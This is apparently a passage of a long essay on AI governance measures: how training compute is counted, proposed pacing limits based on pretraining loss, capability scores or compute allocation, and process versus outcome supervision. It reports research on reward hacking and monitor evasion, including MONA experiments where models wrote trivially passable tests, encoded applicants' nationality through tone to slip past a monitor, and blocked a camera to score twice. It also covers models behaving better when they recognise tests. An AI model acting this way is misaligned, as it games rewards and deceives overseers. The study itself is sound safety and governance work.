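The same problem arises when a company reports its costs in money. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2024 that its model DeepSeek-V3 had cost less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues call this figure misleadingly low because it left out the cost of training R1, a stronger DeepSeek model from which DeepSeek-V3 was partly distilled. They conclude that the real cost was much greater but can't say by how much, because DeepSeek had not published R1's cost.

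DeepSeek's technical report calculated the training cost by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and it stated that the result excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure is useful as the price of one official training run, but it is misleading when someone compares it with another company's whole development budget.

The company in the example could report a similar range of costs. Its 10,000 chips ran for a total of about 4.2 million hours, which would cost $8.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the rest of its computing was equally efficient, the synthetic data would add another $8.3 million and the teacher about $69 million. The company could truthfully report $8.3 million for the training run or $86 million for everything.

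Rules differ on whether the compute used to train R1, DeepSeek-V3's teacher, should count toward DeepSeek-V3's total. The Commission's guidelines would exclude it and count only the compute used to generate private training data with R1. Casper and colleagues would count both. They would also set a separate threshold for money spent, partly because people can write training data at great expense with almost no compute.

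### The case for a narrow count

The Frontier Model Forum wants safety measures to be proportionate to what a model can do, so it would count only the operations that make the final model more capable. Casper and colleagues reply that this lets developers keep large parts of their work out of the count. Each side is right about some operations.

The Forum has the better argument for excluding recomputation. Recomputing a result gives the same value as storing it, so the extra operations can't improve the model. If they counted, two identical models could have totals of 6·10²⁴ and 8·10²⁴ FLOP only because one was trained on chips with less memory. Casper and colleagues list this exclusion among the loopholes, but a developer seems to have little to gain by shifting work into recomputation.

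Casper and colleagues have a stronger case for counting discarded versions. The Forum would leave these out because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. But developers sometimes train several models with different settings and release whichever performs best. Suppose a company trains ten candidates with 2·10²⁴ FLOP each. The Forum would count 2·10²⁴ FLOP for the released model, while Casper and colleagues would count 2·10²⁵. The other nine did contribute something, because the company needed them to find the best one.

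The Commission's guidelines are ambiguous about whether the nine discarded models count. They exclude exploratory research that only helps people learn better methods, and that exclusion could cover these models. But they count discarded data because the developer needed all of it to find the best part, and that reason applies equally to discarded models.

Counting everything can also mislead. Suppose another company uses the 5·10²⁵ FLOP teacher to train a tiny student for a phone, and the student's own training takes only 10²² FLOP. If the teacher's training counts, the phone model's total is five times the EU threshold, although it may be able to do little more than summarise messages. If the teacher has ten students, the same 5·10²⁵ FLOP appears in ten totals. This is harmless if the figure only prompts a closer look, but it would be a serious flaw if every model over the threshold automatically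 had heavy duties.

Safety work creates another difficulty. Suppose a model has used 9.8·10²⁴ FLOP and its developer wants to spend 3·10²³ more on training it to refuse criminal requests. The Commission includes all training that directly changes the parameters, so this would push the total to 1.01·10²⁵ and give the developer a reason to skip the safety training. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, but developers could describe ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would have to justify each exemption in a report that others can audit.

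Finally, the Forum recommends that when several versions of one model exceed a threshold, the developer report only the best one every six months, because testing each version would be very expensive and add little information. Casper and colleagues agree that testing near-identical models may be impractical and suggest that regulators could oversee developers or whole families of models.

The critics are largely right to distrust a single total. They ask for an itemised report, which for the example company would list 6·10²⁴ for the training run, 6·10²⁴ for the data (with the share the company kept) and 5·10²⁵ for the teacher. Anyone could then calculate all four totals and choose the one that suits the purpose. The Commission asks developers that cross the threshold to report one number, to two significant figures, and to describe how they estimated it.

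The critics have weaker evidence that developers would exploit a narrow count. DeepSeek's figure shows how much such a count can leave out, but Casper and colleagues cite no developer that moved compute to stay below a legal threshold. They rely instead on the incentive to do so, which became stronger in the EU only in August 2026, when fines became possible. Westover and Sheffield (2026), who work on a related definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer counting too much to counting too little.

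### Compute spent when people use the model

All three sets of rules concern creating a model, so they leave out the compute used to answer users. Answering needs only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2·10¹⁵ FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer, including its reasoning. Writing 3 billion answers of that length takes as much compute as training the model did.

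Most of this spending reflects how popular the model is, so a regulator would learn little about risk by adding it to the training total. Answering three billion questions about cooking doesn't make a model more dangerous. The compute per answer matters more, because a model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer. A developer could keep a model's training just under the threshold and make up for some of the lost ability with longer reasoning. The extra compute is then used after training, and the customer often pays for it. A regulator could detect this by testing the model with a generous allowance of reasoning tokens.

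The line between training and use isn't always clear either. If a company trains its next model on private answers that the current one wrote for customers, the Commission's rule on synthetic data, read literally, would count the compute used to generate those answers. But the company would have used that compute anyway to serve its customers.

Both training and use can also run on several cloud providers' machines, in which case each provider sees only part of the total.

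### Low figures with nothing hidden

The designers of the penalties on tokens or running time want the cost itself to be low, but regulators who set a training-compute threshold mostly care about what a model can do, and they count compute because it is a rough guide to that. A company that finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute has made a real saving, but the model also falls lower relative to the threshold without being any safer.

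Anthropic's models seem to be an example. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models.

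*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, reports Anthropic's clarification that its figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. The low numbers therefore don't come from leaving out those later stages. IT之家's report doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data, so some of the models might exceed 10²⁶ if those were counted. A reply to the post also points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

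Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A company arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own models is more credible than one arguing for an exemption. However, outsiders can't compare the companies' efficiency while most keep their compute secret.

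The EU already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ and has the opposite problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023. The Commission included a review in its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to a change.

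Raising the EU threshold would exempt models that are no longer among the most advanced, but it would also exempt efficient models that are. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 4·10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take 5·10²⁴ in 2026. A threshold of 10²⁵ would then miss the new model but still cover a less efficient one that was no more capable. Casper and colleagues recommend regular updates, perhaps every three or six months. More frequent updates would help account for the general trend, but any single threshold would still treat efficient and wasteful developers differently. Pretraining loss, which developers often express as perplexity, would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

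## Where should a limit on the pace of AI development be measured?

Legal compute thresholds determine which models get closer oversight. Some developers now want to go further and slow their own progress, which they call pacing, until people can better understand and monitor AI. The optimizer here is a company that has agreed to a limit but still wants to build the best model it can within that limit. The cost is AI ability that arrives before people can oversee it.

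The number of operations in a training run is a poor measure of the pace of AI development. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of a post on pacing by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan believes a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, as reported by IT之家, says that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

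### What pretraining loss records

Developers train a language model in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then reinforcement learning on tasks such as science problems and programming. Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage only. The developer runs the model on text kept out of training and checks how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

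loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss on them is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3, or about 1.03. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.8, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

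### Pachocki's common limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards, and he proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

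Pachocki's main reason for using loss is that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. He expects more of them when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be, and developers may not be testing for them. Loss could still give a warning. It also summarises broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and can be measured before reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

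He also admits four weaknesses listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Developers are hard to compare. A loss figure doesn't show which dangerous things a model can do, and it misses progress made outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

The limit could apply soon. OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier pace.

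It is less clear how much ability these figures represent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that METR, where Cotra and colleagues work, puts the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, but that measures of ability did not speed up by as much. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't bring a fixed gain in ability, which makes it hard to know where to set a limit.

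Some of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

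### Loss depends on how a model cuts up text

Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and this changes the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln p for the whole passage is 120 in both. One model divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, so their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. If developers had to stop when the loss per token fell below 0.70, only the second developer would have to stop.

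Davidmanheim raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), on the day Pachocki's proposal appeared. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard. They seem to be right about the adjustment, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models in the example the same figure. But Davidmanheim objects that people who want a common rule shouldn't leave it to others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

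Developers could also loosen an unadjusted limit for themselves by using larger tokens. If the second developer split the passage into 150 larger tokens, its loss would rise to 0.80 without any change in how well its model predicts.

### Kaplan's first objection: loss misses later gains

Kaplan answered in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

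First, reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

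A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points and the loss barely moved. Anthropic's figures show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (The two companies measure loss on different text, so Anthropic's lower figures don't mean that its models predict better.)

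This is strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, since he also mentions other measurements without settling which ones.

### The second: a worse loss costs almost nothing

A developer facing this limit wants its loss to look high, and a bad result is easier to produce than a good one. Kaplan points out that customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by letting it rise. The developer could change how it finishes pretraining, add a second training objective, train the model to generate text by a method that doesn't predict one token at a time, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Any of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the final model. A developer could also adopt these methods without planning to cheat, just by keeping whichever gives the best final model within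 the limit.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, one such token in the test makes its loss infinite. That trick would be obvious, but the researchers expect subtler ones to exist.

They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train suspicious models further to bring out hidden ability. If a developer reports a loss of 0.75 and a short round of ordinary training brings it down to 0.69, the first figure was misleading. But auditors may struggle to decide what counts as gaming. For example, a developer might have good reasons for training a model to predict several tokens at once, and this could make its ordinary loss less informative.

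Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though easy to sabotage on a particular set of test data. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to the same post, expects that developers could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. The two views are compatible if the limit has good auditors, because sabotaging a known test is the kind of gaming auditors are most likely to find.

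### The third: effort would move into reinforcement learning

If a limit applies only to pretraining, Kaplan expects developers to apply much more intense reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into that second stage. This would be the simplest form of cost shifting, because the same training would continue past the point where anyone records the loss.

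Kaplan thinks this could also make models more dangerous. Anthropic's models practise on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments. If one of these environments rewards the wrong behaviour, intense training strengthens that behaviour and teaches the model to chase scores. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese account, reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

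His other evidence is a comparison of four Claude models that went into the second stage at the same time. Those with larger and stronger base models behaved better in automated tests. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. And the four models differ in the strength of their base models, whereas Kaplan worries about combining a weak base model with a lot of reinforcement learning. A direct test would compare the behaviour of two models that end up equally capable, one that gained more of its ability from pretraining and one that gained more from reinforcement learning.

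Stronger base models carry a separate risk because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he argues that better pretraining also strengthens the models used as monitors, and he judges that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning free is the greater risk. His judgment depends on whether monitors improve as fast as the models they watch, which his figures don't show.

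### Would a loss limit still help?

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think it would. They consider a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this limit is incomplete because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but not harmful, and that other limits could be added later. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and that auditors would probably notice the worst gaming.

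But they take Kaplan's first objection seriously. Today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI system that does AI research better than any human. That system could then probably help build more capable systems while its developer stayed within the limit.

Their other main worry is that unused pretraining methods would pile up, because the limit stops a company from using better methods but not from looking for them. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes a similar point to Anthropic, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

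Suppose a limit lasts six months and research continues at a rate that would have lowered the loss by 0.156 a year. When the limit ends, the first new model could lower the loss by 0.078 at once, three times the difference between o3 and GPT-4.5. A competitor could also steal the unused methods and apply them during the pause. The example is probably too pessimistic, because researchers learn less when they can't test their methods in large training runs.

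Even so, the new abilities would arrive later than without the limit. Larsen and colleagues argue that accumulated unused progress makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. In the example, whether it does depends on how people use the six months.

The same problem affects any pause that covers only training runs. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic will postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay alone would not slow the search for better methods, but moving researchers to security and alignment would. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that pacing works much better if it slows research on methods as well as training runs.

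### Measuring the finished model

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: the general ability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measurements would include what models gain from reinforcement learning. He argues that a capability score is harder to game, because a company can lower it only by making its product worse or misreporting the result.

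That argument holds for products but is weaker for models that a company keeps to itself, because no customer would complain if the company tested such a model under poor conditions and reported a low score. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best it had released. A limit that applied only at release would miss such an internal model, even though it may do the most to speed up research.

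Kaplan proposes placing independent evaluators inside the company, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. He also connects his measurements to an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait some days after training a new model before using it for capabilities research. The wait would leave time to test the model.

The combined score would still leave out abilities that no test covers and methods that researchers have found but not yet used. A company under this limit would have a reason to keep looking for methods and to improve its models in ways the score doesn't reflect.

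The waiting period is also hard to check. Lifland points out that auditors would have to confirm that none of the company's computers were running the restricted model, and that the company wasn't doing the same research through models already on sale, whether its own or a competitor's. He concludes that nearly every pacing plan depends on knowing what a company's computers are doing.

### Counting all of a company's compute

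Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to measure exactly that. Their plan has four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, who or what started it, the data involved and any further jobs it launched.
2. AI systems and people classify each job by whether it helps improve AI capabilities. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much of its capacity is idle.
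3. The company publishes the division of its compute, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.

The company would then move compute away from research on capabilities. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Before, percent | After, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities, including customer answers later used in training | 66 | 20 |
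| Other answers to customers | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research and development | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

In a post of the same name, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, so governments should use the time to agree on something more lasting.

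The plan covers both stages of training and the experiments behind them, so a developer gains nothing by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It also reduces the build-up of unused methods, because finding them takes experiments, which the limit leaves less compute for. A developer can't escape the limit by making its loss look worse, because the limit doesn't depend on how good the resulting model is.

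Dean and Larsen don't think their basic version would work under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that the error would be about 6 percent with extra auditing. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent could really be using 21 percent, which is two fifths more than the limit allows. This would still be far below the 66 percent in their example.

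They name two weak points that a company could exploit without an outright lie: computing done outside the company, and capabilities research that it classifies as something else. Outside computing is the harder problem if good models need little computing. backslashN worries that Anthropic's low figures undermine plans in which governments publish better training methods and rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, there are more of them to monitor.

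To catch misclassified work, Dean and Larsen would have the company describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute outside that category really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96 percent of the time. If the share were only 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. Readers would also have to recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's own description.

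It helps to define capabilities work strictly. Dean and Larsen include any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes the model safer. Westover and Sheffield note that the definition hardest to evade would count everything an AI company does. They reject it because companies would have no compute left for safety research or for serving the public, and public access helps outsiders learn what the models can do. They treat activities that need little computing as negligible, so a researcher's good idea isn't counted until someone tests it.

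A company under this limit would try to get more from each chip-hour. If better methods doubled what a chip-hour achieves, 15 percent of the company's compute would do what 30 percent did before. Because the limit is a share of total compute, the company could also double its chips, double its research on capabilities, and still report 15 percent. Serving more customers would help pay for the added chips. Publishing total chip-hours along with the percentages would reveal that growth, but only a limit on the total hours spent on capabilities would stop it.

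## Is it better to measure the process than the result?

A limit on a company's compute applies to the process of developing a model, while a limit on loss or on a capability score applies to the result. Similarly, the designer of any penalty must choose whether to measure the work as it happens or what it produces.

1. Costs arise in the process.
2. A result is only a summary of the process, so very different processes can lead to the same result.
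3. A measure of the process therefore leaves an optimizer less room to hide costs.

Measuring only the process captures the tokens, electricity and chip-hours used to produce a result, but misses costs that arise later. A reader spends time on an answer after the model has written it, and a user may regret following advice a month after getting it.

A result can include all the cost that matters, as a building's electricity bill does, even though it usually leaves out most of what happened.

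The conclusion also depends on how much of the process the record covers. Suppose the government taxes the coal that the factory burns instead of the smoke from its chimney. The tax now covers smoke that leaves through the roof vent or at night, because all of it comes from coal. But the owner no longer has a reason to fit a filter, because a filter removes soot without saving coal. The owner can also still avoid the tax by buying metal from across the river.

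### Grading the steps or the answer

Process supervision means rewarding or penalising the steps that lead to a result, and outcome supervision means rewarding only the result. Mathematics is convenient for comparing them because the answers are known and people can check each step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested process and outcome supervision on primary-school maths problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those with the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate solutions worked out by people. In the test, the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. They selected one by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model trained on final answers to predict whether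 a solution was correct.

| Supervision | Selection method | Wrong answers, percent | Faulty reasoning among right answers, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Process | Most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome | Reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Process | Reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |

The two kinds of training gave similar answers but differed in their reasoning, which the outcome reward didn't measure. In one problem, a man uses 6 face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. An outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and correctly answered 12. The figures for reasoning are uncertain, because the people who checked the steps often disagreed. The 19.8 percent error rate could be as low as 7.9 percent if both checkers had to find a mistake, or as high as 31.7 percent if only one did.

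The reasoning also improved without process supervision. The reward model had learned only from final answers, but it agreed with people's judgements of individual steps 85 percent of the time. Training the outcome-supervised model on the reward model's scores cut faulty reasoning from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not work outside mathematics. A bad step in mathematics usually ruins the answer, but in other fields it can improve the measured result, for example when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

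Lightman and colleagues later found a clearer advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used harder problems and 800,000 human judgements of single steps, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the earlier study. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. Its picks were correct for 78 percent of a representative set of test problems, significantly more than the picks of a reward model trained on final answers. But they didn't train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the reward model, so the experiment didn't test whether an optimizer could exploit the reward model.

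### Why later models learned mostly from results

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or steps, because models in training learn to exploit them and retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing. It instead trained R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and the model's accuracy on a competition exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds that DeepSeek dropped step-by-step rewards also because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

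R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the reward didn't penalise. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This small piece of process supervision slightly lowered performance.

There is also a theoretical case for rewarding results. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible situations, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps. If the data needed grew with the square of the number of steps, a 10-step task could need 100 times as much, compared with about 1,000 times if it doubled with every step. But the theorem is only about how much data training needs, and a model can learn efficiently from a reward that leaves out an important cost.

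Later experiments confirm that outcome rewards can reinforce bad reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found that an outcome-trained model sometimes jumped to the correct answer without deriving it. When they made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83 percent of the problems where it had made such a jump, compared with 63 percent of those where it had reached the right answer through other kinds of faulty reasoning. They suspect the model partly remembered answers from pretraining.

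Mang and colleagues next had a second model score whole solutions against a marking scheme for each problem, and used the scores as the reward. They then gave the trained model 1,024 attempts at each problem in a competition exam. It found at least one solution with both a correct answer and sound reasoning for 62.6 percent of the problems, up from 26.7 percent with outcome training. It found at least one correct answer, with or without sound reasoning, for 83.9 percent, up from 57.9 percent. The model therefore still reached many correct answers without a sound solution.

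A single reward for a whole response also treats good and bad steps alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 18.2 percent of the steps in responses with right answers were wrong but still rewarded, while 49.9 percent of the steps in responses with wrong answers were correct but still penalized.

Rewarding steps has its own problems. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model can exploit systematic errors in the model that scores its steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards can produce overly long reasoning if nothing constrains the reasoning as a whole. If every valid step earns 0.1 points, a 20-step proof earns twice as much as a 10-step proof of the same result, unless a length penalty offsets this.

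Step records are also less informative about agents. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models rewarded only for judging whether a whole attempt was correct. The models also got better at finding the first faulty step, but they improved less on agent tasks than on mathematics. The paper attributes this to agents often failing by leaving something out, such as a search they should have made. The record may then contain no clearly faulty step.

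Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb, to reward outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them exists and to supervise the process otherwise, still seems reasonable. Checking the answer to a mathematics problem is a reliable measure, but it is complete only if nobody needs the reasoning.

### Four objections to measuring upstream

The optimizer may write the record itself. A model, for example, writes its own reasoning, and Uesato and colleagues caution that this text need not match the computation inside the network. The best remedy is to use records that the optimizer doesn't write. The software that runs a model can count its tokens and tool calls whatever the model writes about them. Someone can also compare a company's log with an outside record. If the log shows 60 million chip-hours but the company's data centres used enough electricity for 80 million, a quarter of the computing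 is missing from the log. This works for quantities but not for purposes, since nobody can distinguish safety research from any other job by reading an electricity meter.

Penalising inputs can also discourage useful ones. Suppose a coding agent's tests cost 10 cents of computing and lower the chance of a bug from 30 to 10 percent. If a bug costs the user $1, the tests save 20 cents on average and are worth running. But an agent whose reward counts the cost of computing and not the cost of the bug will skip them.

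Economists have studied a similar problem with taxes on intermediate goods, which firms buy to make other products. Diamond and Mirrlees (1971), in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production*, proved the production efficiency theorem. It implies that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what consumers buy and leave intermediate goods untaxed. For example, a bakery might have the choice of slicing its bread with a $10 machine or $12 of extra labour. A $3 tax on the machine would make the bakery choose the labour, which wastes $2 and raises no revenue. A tax on bread would raise money without affecting that choice.

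The theorem assumes that the government can tax every consumer good at a suitable rate and that firms keep no untaxed pure profits. It also concerns raising revenue, so it doesn't rule out taxing coal for the harm that burning it does. A tax on inputs may be more practical if sellers can easily hide their final sales. A good reply to the objection is to charge the coding agent the true cost of computing, whatever the computing is used for, and to charge it for bugs as well. A designer could instead exempt useful inputs, as Casper and colleagues would exempt some safety work from compute counts, but then someone has to decide which inputs qualify.

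Recording and checking everything is expensive. Uesato and colleagues estimate that outcome supervision needed 1 to 4 tokens of human input per problem, while the worked solutions needed hundreds. But storing a record usually costs much less than having a person read it, so a designer can store everything and check a random sample. Suppose a company gains $1 million by hiding a cost in one project, and auditors examine 5 percent of projects. Hiding the cost then loses money on average once the fine exceeds $20 million, provided the auditors recognise the hidden cost when they see it and the company can pay.

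Finally, rewarding or penalising a record can make it less useful as evidence, because a capable agent may learn to hide unwanted behaviour from the monitor instead of avoiding it (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). One remedy is to keep some records out of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues instead propose to stop rewarding steps for their later results.

### MONA: approving steps by foresight

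MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick many steps in advance. MONA removes those later rewards. For step i of an episode with T steps, the two methods maximise:

- Ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T
- MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is the overseer's approval, a prediction of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but training favours only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

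Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three test environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but ignored how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate, thorough set of tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

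In another environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

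The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused this hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality indirectly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent in a gridworld earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. If that takes 10 extra steps, the agent gains a net 0.9 points. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data from runs with neural networks. The agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA, where it did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

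These experiments weaken the simple argument for measuring the process. In all three environments, the agents with ordinary training also received feedback on individual steps, but they still learned to cheat. MONA prevented this by changing which rewards counted for each step, without collecting more information.

The main drawback is that a MONA agent is unlikely to learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, and which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They expect MONA to achieve less measured reward almost by definition, and in 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests.

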